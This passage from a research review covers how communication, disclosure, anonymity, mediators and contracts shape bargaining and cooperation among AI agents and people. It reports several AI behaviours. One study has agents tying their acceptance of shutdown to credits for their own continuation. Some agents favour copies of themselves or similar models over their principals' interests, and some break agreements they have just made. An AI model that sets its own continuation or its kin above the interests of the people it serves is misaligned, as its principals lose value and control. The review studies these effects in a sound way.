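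Claude Sonnet 5 instead rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. It had been missing good trades, and with exact values it proposed better ones, so both agents gained. GPT-6 Luna also improved, from 68.9% to 79.0%, while GPT-5.1 fell from 97.2% to 88.4%. In these four cases, full disclosure helped the models that could still find better trades and harmed those already close to the maximum.

The wording of the instructions probably encouraged hard bargaining. Erdogan and colleagues told agents to pursue only their own utility, not to accept an offer merely because it gave them a gain, and to use exact values, if they had them, to calculate the other agent's gain. A principal that cared about fairness or keeping a trading partner might see less harm from disclosure.

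### How exact information can prevent a trade

Disclosure did the most damage in a third setting, a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. They each named one price at the same time and could not talk. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of the two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

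Suppose a seller has a cost of 30 and a buyer values the good at 70. If both know this, the seller may ask 60 and the buyer may bid 40, each trying to capture most of the gain. They then don't trade and lose a gain of 40. Any price between 30 and 70 would be stable if both expected it, so they need to coordinate on one price even though they prefer different ones. If they know only rankings, each is less sure what price the other would accept and has more reason to name one close to its own cost or value.

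The results fit this explanation. With full disclosure, sellers of every model set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers of nine models bid further below their values. The total gain fell for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Almost all of the gain would still have been available if every profitable pair formed by the auction had traded. The losses for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were especially large where even the least valuable worthwhile trade left a wide margin to bargain over.

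The table compares five models in the three settings, with the result under coarse disclosure first and the result under full disclosure second. Where Erdogan and colleagues report only the direction of a change, the table shows only the direction. The bargaining figures are normalised Nash products, which are lower when agents fail to agree or when the division is unequal.

| Model | Barter, share of maximum gain | Six-message bargaining, Nash product | Auction, share of maximum gain |
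|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% to 90.8% | 0.71 to 0.83 | Fell |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% to 88.4% | 0.77 to 0.57 | 98.9% to 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% to 85.6% | Rose | 93.6% to 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fell | Rose | 94.6% to 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell | 0.71 to 0.17 | 97.4% to 62.1% |

In single-good bargaining, full disclosure improved the overall score for seven of the ten models. But, as with GPT-5.1 in the four-message negotiations, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose (from 80% to 100%) while the average Nash product of its deals fell (from 0.89 to 0.17). The agents proposed more balanced prices than before but agreed on very unequal ones, with sellers that moved first taking 98.7% of the gain.

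These patterns partly hold when different models bargain with each other. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. Full disclosure reduced the total gain in auctions for every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In barter, it raised the gain for Sonnet 5 with Grok 4.3 by 10.8 to 23.8 points, depending on the type of market, but lowered the gain for GPT-5.1 with Gemini by 9.6 points in two of the three types.

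### Who needs the detail

The barter results above come from markets with only two resources, where knowing which one the other agent prefers is nearly enough to find the best trade. Erdogan and colleagues also tested six and ten resources. With ten, full disclosure produced a larger total gain than coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models and barely changed the result for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1, which did worse with exact values in the two-resource game, rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Good trades were harder to find with ten resources, so the benefit of help in finding them outweighed the losses from harder bargaining. The ten-resource test used variants of only six underlying markets, but its results fit the expectation that communication matters more when there is more to settle.

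Exact figures can go to a mediator instead of the bargainers. In 30 of the two-resource markets, Erdogan and colleagues gave them to their mediator, which was instructed to maximise the total gain and proposed a single trade. With full disclosure, the mediator came close to the maximum for all four models tested. Agents that bargained directly did better with coarse disclosure than with full. When the mediator had only coarse information or less, direct bargaining did better than mediation, because the agents could learn from each other's replies and the mediator could not. The comparison tests the whole arrangement, so it does not isolate the effect of who held the information.

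Telling one side more about the other helps it only if it can use what it learns, which can depend on who moves first. In bargaining limited to two messages, Erdogan and colleagues gave some sellers the buyer's exact value without telling the buyer. For all ten models, sellers that moved first gained more than they did under coarse disclosure. When the buyer moved first, the seller could only accept or reject, and for nine models it did no better or did worse than under coarse disclosure.

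### Whether more turns help

More turns let agents ask questions, correct mistakes and make counteroffers. In the barter game, Erdogan and colleagues raised the limit from two messages to twelve. GPT-5.1's share of the maximum gain rose by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points with full disclosure. Eight of the ten models benefited more from the extra messages when they started with less information, so conversation can replace some disclosure.

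Extra turns can also limit the first mover's power. In single-good bargaining with full disclosure, raising the limit from two messages to six increased the average Nash product of Claude Opus 5.5's deals from 0.24 to 0.92 and GPT-6 Sol's from 0.06 to 0.83. But agents can use the extra turns to hold out. When GPT-5.1 bargained with a copy of itself under a six-message limit, 17 of 30 negotiations with full disclosure reached the last possible offer, compared with 5 of 30 with coarse disclosure. In 13 of those 17, the agent making the final offer demanded more than it had in its previous one.

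Twelve messages also carry more words than two, so these comparisons don't show whether taking turns is useful in itself. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of more turns from that of more words by fixing the total length of the conversation. Each agent could use up to 128 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, divided equally over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Agents could always split a two-turn conversation into shorter pieces, so well-coordinated agents should never do worse with more turns.

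The games were purely cooperative, so neither agent had any reason to lie or hold out. In one, each agent saw a position from the same chess game, and together they had to decide which came first. In others, one agent described a picture for its partner to pick out of a set, or both agents searched for the one person listed in both their databases. These games therefore test grounding without the self-interest that complicates Yao and colleagues' results.

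Eisenstein and colleagues tested five models on 1,000 examples of each task. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or fell when agents had more turns available, and in the picture-matching games, it fell for every model. The main reason was that agents guessed too soon. When matching photographs with 16 turns available, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four on average, even though its instructions encouraged it to ask for clarification when unsure.

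Accuracy in the database game rose with more turns, mainly because agents tended to name one person per turn and so had more chances to name the right one. A program that named people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 16-turn version.

In earlier research, people playing a similar photograph game succeeded 86–91% of the time, using about 60 tokens per conversation. The comparison with the models is rough because the people spoke, had no limit on turns or words, and chose from more pictures. Most of the models in the study are well behind the best current models, although the newer Gemini Flash models that Eisenstein and colleagues added showed similar trends.

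In the chess game, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash accepted correct suggestions far more often than incorrect ones, so blind agreement does not seem to explain the failures. Using every available turn does not guarantee success either. Sonnet 4.5 was the most likely of Yao and colleagues' agents to use all its messages, yet copies of it did worse together than copies of GPT-5 mini, which often stopped early.

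### Choosing what to reveal

A channel can therefore fail for reasons other than conveying too little information, although agents do need enough information to find a good deal. Facts about what is feasible, such as which resources each side needs, clear up misunderstandings and prevent proposals that could never work. These facts help most when there are many possible trades or little time to discuss them.

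Revealing the least that each side would accept is riskier. It can also help a weak model find a better trade, but it lets a strong one work out how much it can demand. The danger is greatest when everyone makes a single simultaneous demand, as in the auctions, because nobody can revise a demand that turns out to be too ambitious. A principal that must reveal something could start with a ranking of its priorities and keep its reservation price private unless the talks stall.

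An agent that knows both kinds of fact may still not compare its final action with what it has just agreed. A system for agents could require both sides to confirm the same written terms, and could then check each order against those terms before the order takes effect. Yao and colleagues recommend measures of this general kind but did not test them.

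## Anonymous and identified counterparts

In the resource game, some agents broke agreements they had just proposed. Breaking an agreement hurts an agent more if its next partner finds out, which depends on what the channel reveals about who is bargaining. People call a channel anonymous when it hides any of several facts about a party, and hiding each one has a different effect.

### What an anonymous channel can hide

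| Hidden fact | What the other side can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Name | Retaliate outside the negotiation, or discriminate on the basis of what the name suggests |
| Past conduct | Reward or punish a reputation |
| Whether the party is a human or a machine | Treat machines differently from people |
| Which model or principal is behind an agent | Recognise a copy of itself, exploit a model's known habits, or set a price by the principal's wealth |

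A channel can hide some facts about a counterpart and show others. An eBay username hides the seller's name but is linked to a record of past sales. A company may label its chatbot as a machine without saying which model it runs on.

Hiding an agent's model from its counterpart matters because models bargain differently. A buyer might hold out for better terms if it knew the seller was Qwen3-Max, which favoured buyers when it played both sides of the supply contract. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that willingness to cooperate also varies between developers and between generations of models.

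### Reputation and exposure

The main argument for identifying counterparts is that a visible record can make their promises credible. Suppose each party gets 30 from a deal that both honour, a party that cheats an honest partner gets 37, and both get 17 if neither trusts the other. Cheating gains 7 once, but if later partners see the record and refuse to trust the cheat, it loses 13 in every later deal. With an 80% chance of another deal after each one, a party can expect four more, so the cheat loses 52 on average. If the channel hides past conduct, the cheat gains 7 without this later loss.

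Partners can track an agent's record under a lasting pseudonym, so they don't need its real name. An agent that cheats could take a new pseudonym, but partners could deter this by refusing to trust any newcomer in its first deal. An agent that changed its name would then lose 13 if there was another deal, or 10.4 on average, which is more than it gains by cheating. Honest newcomers would lose the same amount.

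The argument for anonymity is that parties can explore terms without revealing who they are. A supplier may not want its other customers to learn that it would accept a lower price, and an employee may fear that asking about shorter hours for less pay will harm their standing even if no deal follows. For AI developers, similar fears are an argument for anonymous reporting. Anonymity also prevents bias by hiding facts that might lead a counterpart to offer worse terms.

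A pseudonym with a record of past conduct can offer some of the benefits of both anonymity and identification. The record makes the party's promises credible, and withholding the name reduces the risks of exposure and bias, which come mostly from names. The pseudonym protects less well if the record reveals who the party is, as a list of unusual purchases might.

### Names, faces and numbers in group talk

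In *Facebook-to-Facebook* (2015), Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk compared identified and anonymous talk among 220 American students. In every round of one game, students in groups of four each chose how many of their ten tokens to keep and how many to put in a shared fund. Each token in the fund paid half a token to every member, so contributing always cost the individual and benefited the group. After ten rounds, the students joined new groups, talked for ten minutes and played ten more rounds together.

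Other students played a trust game, in which a sender could pass on any part of $10. The researchers tripled whatever was sent, and the receiver chose how much to return. Each student played once before talking in a group of four, and once afterwards with somebody from that group.

| How people talked | What identified a speaker | Average contribution out of 10 tokens, before and after | Average amount sent out of $10, before and after |
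|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Face and voice | 3.9, then 9.9 | $5.83, then $9.17 |
| Facebook group | Name, photograph and profile | 3.5, then 9.1 | $4.17, then $8.42 |
| Anonymous chat | An identification number | 5.0, then 9.2 | $6.67, then $9.83 |
| No talk | Nothing | 3.7, then 3.6 | $6.58, then $6.17 |

All three kinds of talk raised contributions and trust, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. In 23 of the 25 groups that talked before playing with the shared fund, members contributed almost everything until the last round or two. Talk also changed what people expected of strangers. Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2020), in *Communication, Expectations and Trust*, reported that the number of senders who expected to get back a fair share (two-thirds of the tripled sum) rose from 4 to 10 out of 12 in the anonymous chat, and from 1 to 9 out of 12 among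 those who met in person.

People therefore didn't need names to make and keep a promise. They knew they would play next with the people they were talking to, so even though they couldn't tell who had made a promise, they knew it applied to the coming game. Anonymous chat might work much less well if people didn't know this.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect of anonymity, because only 6 to 10 groups used each medium in each game. Contributions after talking were also so close to the maximum that a better medium had little room to raise them further. The Facebook group and the chat differed in format as well as in what they revealed, so even a clear difference in results would not have isolated the effect of identity.

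### Bargaining when the medium hides gender

Greenberg and Petrie (2025), in *Communication architecture affects gender differences in negotiation*, varied identity in bargaining itself. In their experiment, 462 American students each negotiated the price of an imaginary good with four different partners. The buyer's value was between 45 and 55 and the seller's cost between 10 and 20, so there was always a large gain to divide. Pairs had five minutes, and the gain shrank every 20 seconds after the third minute.

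Four of the six media revealed a partner's gender through a face, a voice or both. The other two were plain chat and a voice call in which software raised the pitch of everyone's voice. When asked afterwards, 74% of people who had used a medium that revealed gender correctly recalled the gender of all four partners, compared with 28% of those who had used the altered-voice call and 2% of those who had used chat.

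Where the medium revealed gender, women earned an average of $16.78 and men $17.88, a gap of 6.2%. The gap was largest when a man and a woman bargained with each other. Where the medium hid gender, there was no gap, and both averaged about $16.40 by chat and $17.30 with altered voices. Hiding gender lowered men's earnings by about $1 and did not raise women's.

The evidence that hiding gender closed the gap is weaker than these averages suggest. The gap differed by $1.12 between media that revealed gender and media that concealed it, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, or 15% after correcting for testing several hypotheses. Earnings depended more on role than on gender, with sellers earning about $2 less than buyers.

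Greenberg and Petrie suggest that honesty may help explain the gap in earnings, but it can't explain why the gap appeared only in media that revealed gender. Among people who stated their value or cost, women were 17 percentage points more likely than men to tell the truth when the medium revealed gender, and the difference was just as large when the medium hid it.

| Medium | Reveals gender | Average time to agree | Negotiations over three minutes | Average earnings |
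|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Yes | 77 seconds | 2.5% | $17.57 |
| Voice | Yes | 83 seconds | 4.5% | $17.40 |
| Altered voice | Mostly not | 93 seconds | 4.7% | $17.36 |
| Voice with chat | Yes | 94 seconds | 9.2% | $17.06 |
| Chat with photograph | Yes | 118 seconds | 16.2% | $17.09 |
| Chat | No | 127 seconds | 18.9% | $16.41 |

Plain chat was the slowest medium and produced the lowest earnings, but anonymity was probably not the main reason. Chat with a photograph was almost as slow, and altering people's voices cost them only 4 cents on average. The delay seems to come mostly from typing, which takes an AI agent almost no time, so a market for agents might be able to hide gender without losing efficiency.

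In Anthropic's marketplace, agents traded under their principals' names, so a counterpart could often have guessed a principal's gender. Language models may have picked up some of people's prejudices from human writing. An experimenter could test this by changing only the name and comparing the offers.

### How people treat a known machine

People often cooperate less with a machine than with another person, which psychologists call the machine penalty. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) note that hiding that the other party is a machine has avoided this penalty in earlier research but can amount to deception. They tested whether a machine's behaviour could remove the penalty without concealment.

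In the experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. If both players cooperated, they got 70 points each, and if both defected, they got 40 each. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Each player sent two messages before choosing. Some students played against other people, and the rest played against GPT-4 agents instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The fair agents considered both players' results but gave somewhat more weight to their own.

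Half the students knew whether they faced people or machines. These students cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents, and even less with selfish ones. The fair agents more often reached agreements to cooperate than pairs of people did, but sometimes broke them.

Wang and colleagues think the fair agents succeeded because they resembled people, who cooperate willingly but withdraw if they expect unfair treatment. The cooperative agents kept every promise, so a student could count on getting 80 instead of 70 by defecting against them. But the personas differed in several ways, including their messages, so the experiment doesn't show that breaking an occasional promise makes people more cooperative.

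The other half of the students knew only that their partners might be humans or machines. The results had the same pattern, with only fair agents matching human partners. An agent's behaviour therefore mattered even when students were unsure whether it was a machine, and withholding the label did not protect cooperative agents from exploitation. The results don't show what would have happened if the students had been sure that the agents were human.

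Repeated play with the same machine produced a different result. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The payoffs were those in the reputation example above, with nothing for a player who cooperated while the other defected. Of the 234 participants, 180 played against GPT-5.2 and knew that it was an AI chatbot. In this group, 54 could not talk to it, 72 could chat before the first round of each game, and 54 could chat before every round. The other 54 participants played against each other and chatted before every round.

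| Partner and chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | About 77% |

A single conversation was enough, probably because GPT-5.2 gave people little to renegotiate. It opened by cooperating in at least about 90% of games, whatever the channel, and was rarely the first to defect. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

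People who could chat cooperated at least as much with GPT-5.2 as with each other, but their strategies differed. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of people playing against another person copied their partner's last move, while nobody did so against GPT-5.2. They also estimate that 40% cooperated whatever happened when playing against GPT-5.2, compared with 15% against a person. These estimates are uncertain because most players cooperated almost all the time, so players seldom had to respond to a defection.

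The comparison between partners has other weaknesses. The games against people took place at a different university, with 40 seconds to chat instead of 120. The games without chat also took place there, so part of the apparent benefit of talking to GPT-5.2 could come from differences between the two groups of participants. Since no pairs of people played without chat, the experiment can't show whether talking removed a machine penalty or there was none to begin with.

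People exploited Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents but not GPT-5.2, most likely because they met each of Wang and colleagues' agents only once. In Anwar and Georgalos's games, the partner remembered every earlier round of the current game, and GPT-5.2 punished defection for longer than people did. GPT-5.2 started each game with no memory of the previous one, so even a short record within one game may be enough to discourage cheating.

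### Telling a language model who it faces

A language model might treat a copy of itself differently from another model, because it can expect a copy to reason in the same way. Long and Teplica (2025) studied this in *The AI in the Mirror* with a game in which two models each receive 10 points a round for 20 rounds. They choose how many to put into a pool, which grows by 60% before they share it equally. A model that contributes nothing while the other contributes everything gets 18 points, so each gains by contributing less. But two copies certain to make the same choice get 16 each if they contribute everything and 10 each if they contribute nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since neither copy's choice causes the other's.

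Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. The models couldn't exchange messages. The table shows how the false claim changed the average contribution when both models had the same instructions.

| Model | Told to value collective welfare, first study | Same, second study | Told to maximise own points, first study | Same, second study |
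|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first study, the label made selfish models contribute more and collective-minded ones less. Most of this effect disappeared in the second study, when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, stopped asking for reasons and no longer repeated the opponent's name every round. The repetition may have contributed to the earlier results, because Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on it, once noting a "SEVENTH reminder" about whom it was playing.

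A third study used real groups of four copies. When told to value collective welfare, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more if it knew that the others were copies, whereas the false label had the opposite effect. A label can therefore raise or lower cooperation, depending on the instructions and the setting.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested newer models with more detailed descriptions of the counterpart. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 each played an agent that had to earn credits to pay its running costs. The agent chose between packages that gave different numbers of credits, or tasks preferred to different degrees, to itself and to another model. The researchers described the other model as the agent's continuation, as a fork of it, or as a model with the same or different weights (the numbers set during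 training) and conversation history. They sometimes added that it had similar goals.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for its continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and valued credits for other models less. It was usually willing to be shut down if its continuation would receive 10,000 credits, but almost never if a fork would. The two descriptions differed only in the words "continuation" and "fork", so the model was responding to the label. Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly every counterpart as highly as its own. It was less protective of a model that tended to spend spare credits on video games, which suggests that information about a counterpart can also prejudice an AI agent against it.

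To test the effect of reputation, Perrault and Wilder told the agents that future counterparts would see their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 then gave other models more credits and more of the tasks they preferred, while Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed. Since the description of the counterpart stayed the same, the first two models were probably responding to how others might treat them later. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models respond strongly to how a task is framed, so they might behave differently in other settings.

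None of these experiments with language models varied identity during a negotiation. The agents chose how much to give, without making offers that the other side could refuse. The results suggest that a visible record could make some agents more generous, but they don't show whether it would lead to more or better deals.

An agent that values the other side's gain as highly as its own may be a risk to its principal, because it has no reason to care about the price, which only divides the surplus. It would rarely miss a worthwhile deal but might give away most of its principal's share. If it does this only when it recognises a copy or a model with similar goals, hiding which model is on the other side would protect the principal.

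Hiding a model's name may not keep it anonymous, because a model facing a copy of itself could recognise its own writing style. Long and Teplica review research showing that models can sometimes distinguish their own text from that of others, but another test found that models could not consistently recognise their own answers. A channel that carries only offers would remove most of these stylistic clues.

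## Direct promises, mediators and binding contracts

A visible record can make a promise credible, because an agent that breaks its word loses later deals. Agents that will never deal with each other again need another reason to cooperate. They can rely on the promise alone, bring in a third party, or accept a contract that somebody enforces.

### What each arrangement changes

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does.

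A direct promise leaves these payoffs alone, so in theory both agents still defect.

A mediator that only proposes terms also leaves the payoffs unchanged, but it can help parties coordinate. The two firms that preferred different contracts chose the same one in only 62% of cases after one round of announcements. If a mediator picks one of the contracts by coin toss, each firm does best to follow the proposal as long as the other does. They then always match, and each has an equal chance of getting the larger share. The coin toss doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent told to cooperate still gains by defecting.

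A mediator that acts for the parties can solve the dilemma. Suppose each agent can delegate its choice to a mediator with a published rule. The mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the other doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other agent also delegates.

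A contract changes the agents' payoffs. For example, two agents might accept a contract under which, if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector must pay the cooperator 2.

| Agent's choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

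Under the contract, each agent does best to cooperate whatever the other does, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. The requirement that both sides accept the contract is important. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each side commits to on its own will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### A promise of one word

Promises should work better in a stag hunt, where each party wants to cooperate if the others do. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2026) tested this with groups of four language models. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. If any of them hunted hare, the hare hunters got 3 each and the stag hunters got nothing. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 30% chance that the other three all hunt it too. If they choose independently,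 each must be about 67% likely to do so.

The groups played three rounds. In some, each agent could broadcast a single word before choosing. When the four agents ran on different models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3), none hunted stag without the broadcast. The published version of the paper reports that the broadcast raised cooperation to 48.3%, while another version gives 96.7%.

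Madmoun and Lahlou also tested groups made up of two pairs, each pair from one model family. Their table gives a cooperation rate of 50.0% for these groups with the word, but their text gives 100%, up from 52.2% without it. The higher figure is probably right, because the agents averaged 30 points with no variation, the most they could earn in three rounds, and only full cooperation would produce that score. Both figures in the table are half those in the text, possibly because the calculation counted each agent's word as an action alongside its choice of what to hunt.

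Agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. "Together" and "cooperate" worked less well, and Madmoun and Lahlou think this was because neither word named the action.

This result doesn't settle Aumann's dispute with Farrell and Rabin, because Aumann's objection doesn't apply to this game. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them into hunting stag. The experiment shows that language models can use a promise when nobody has a reason to lie. People also seem to need a common interest for talk to help. Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, found that talk made people's play more efficient when both players gained from the better outcome, and had limited impact otherwise.

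Some agents may still lie. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) ran 720 trials of a four-player stag hunt with six model families, planting agents that signalled cooperation and then defected. The other agents detected the betrayal within one round, but a substantial fraction went on cooperating. Under the payoffs above, an agent that keeps cooperating gets nothing, but it could get 3 by giving up on the stag.

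Promises can also raise cooperation while lowering average earnings. Madmoun and Lahlou had groups of four play ten rounds of a game in which each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in a shared pot. The pot grew by 60% before the agents divided it equally, so each token returned 0.4 to its contributor. After seeing the contributions, an agent could spend a token to punish another by taking away three of its tokens. Letting the agents talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but average earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Both figures are below the 200 tokens each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

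The losses came from punishment. At those contribution rates, each agent would have earned about 258 tokens without talk and 285 with it if no agent had punished another. Punishment therefore cost each agent about 73 tokens without talk and 158 with it. Madmoun and Lahlou's explanation is that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When they multiplied the pot by four, so that contributing cost an agent nothing, talk raised both earnings and contributions, the latter from 55% to 100%.

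### Steadier play and better play

Talk may also affect how consistently an agent behaves from one round to the next. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had 19,200 pairs of small language models each play ten rounds of one of four games. The games were the prisoner's dilemma; the stag hunt; snowdrift, in which each player does best to do the opposite of the other; and harmony, in which cooperating is best whatever the other does. Half the pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before each round.

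Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Two of the four models accounted for most of this drop.

| Model | Switching, no messages | Switching, messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.4% | 11.3% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 91.7% | 18.2% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 17.5% |

An agent that switches less often between cooperating and defecting does not necessarily do better. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so two agents that alternate in step average 2. They would gain by always cooperating and lose by always defecting, but their score on the measure of switching would be the same either way. An agent that sensibly stops cooperating after its partner cheats also scores worse on this measure.

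In this experiment, the proportion of rounds in which both agents cooperated also rose, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game, and each agent earned between 0.4 and 1.0 more points a round. However, Qwen and Granite switched between cooperating and defecting almost every round, even in the harmony game, where an agent can only lose by defecting. For these two models, messages seem to have corrected this habit more than they built trust. Lorè and colleagues also found that even unrelated text made three of the four models somewhat steadier when they replayed single decisions. Stronger models without this habit may gain much less from messages.

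The effect also depended on how the researchers described the game. They compared play with and without messages in 96 combinations of model, game and setting (such as a business deal or an environmental problem). Messages clearly reduced switching in 71 combinations and increased it in five. In all five, the setting was a social or team interaction.

### When talk makes cooperation worse

Larger models have shown mixed results. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o and of Llama 4 Maverick play two games with and without exchanging messages before each round. They ran the games in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

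In the prisoner's dilemma, messages made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in English and in most of the Arabic games, but less so in Vietnamese. They made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages. The other game, the battle of the sexes, has the same structure as the two firms' choice of contract, so theory predicts that talk will help somewhat. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o coordinated less with messages than without, and Llama 4 Maverick's coordination declined slightly with messages and improved modestly without them.

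Buscemi and colleagues ran each configuration only ten times, and the results for the battle of the sexes are especially uncertain. They didn't establish why talking failed to help, but each agent may have used its message to insist on its own preferred outcome. The differences between languages matter in practice because two firms could test their agents in English and then see them behave differently when bargaining in Vietnamese.

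### Comparing mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of sustaining cooperation that don't depend on believing a promise. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model was told to maximise its own points, and played with every other model and with copies of itself.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. In the fourth game, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so rational players end up at $2, though both would be better off at $5.

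In the repetition condition, the same players met again with 80% probability after each round and could see the last three rounds. In the reputation conditions, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's record. One version showed only the partner's own recent games, and another also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. In the mediator and contract conditions, each agent proposed a mediator or a contract, all the agents voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game. An agent could still refuse to delegate to the mediator or to accept the contract.

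The scores below measure payoffs, not the percentage of cooperative choices. Agents score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Arrangement | Average score, models equally common | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
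| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without any of these arrangements, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Models without reasoning defected as much as those with it.

### Why repetition did worse than contracts and mediators

Theory doesn't predict the ranking. Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediators, contracts, repetition and the fuller kind of reputation can all sustain any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. The mechanisms that depend on future rounds require those rounds to be likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the agents must still coordinate on the better one.

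In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that arrangements differ in how easily an agent can understand what they change and turn that into a good decision. A contract makes this easier by writing down the new incentives, so once it is in force, an agent only needs to compare payoffs. With a mediator, the agent only needs to decide whether to delegate. When a game is repeated, an agent must guess how its partner will respond over several rounds and risk cooperating first. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which gave their partners a reason to defect as well.

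The proposals and votes probably helped too. Voting on a contract also let agents agree on a plan, which agents in the repetition condition had no way to suggest. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. A fairer comparison would let agents in the repetition condition vote on a rule such as "cooperate until somebody defects". Tewolde cautions that the study compares particular versions of each arrangement, and that other versions could produce a different ranking.

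Repetition nearly caught up after selection, when the models that handled it badly had become rare. Its lower score in the mixed population therefore reflects which models were playing as well as the arrangement itself. The same is true of mediation, where GPT-4o scored only 0.243. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as the best choice but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

The poor results for reputation weaken the case for relying on agents' public records. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history, and they defected against 80–100% of partners that had just defected. With the fuller record, an agent could see whether a past defection had been a justified punishment, but models scored lower when they had it. They may have struggled to interpret so much history. They also had no shared rule for what counted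 as a good record, though a real marketplace could supply one through ratings.

Contracts produced the largest total gain in the mixed population but divided it unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent can therefore use a contract to resolve a social dilemma and still get a poor result for its principal.

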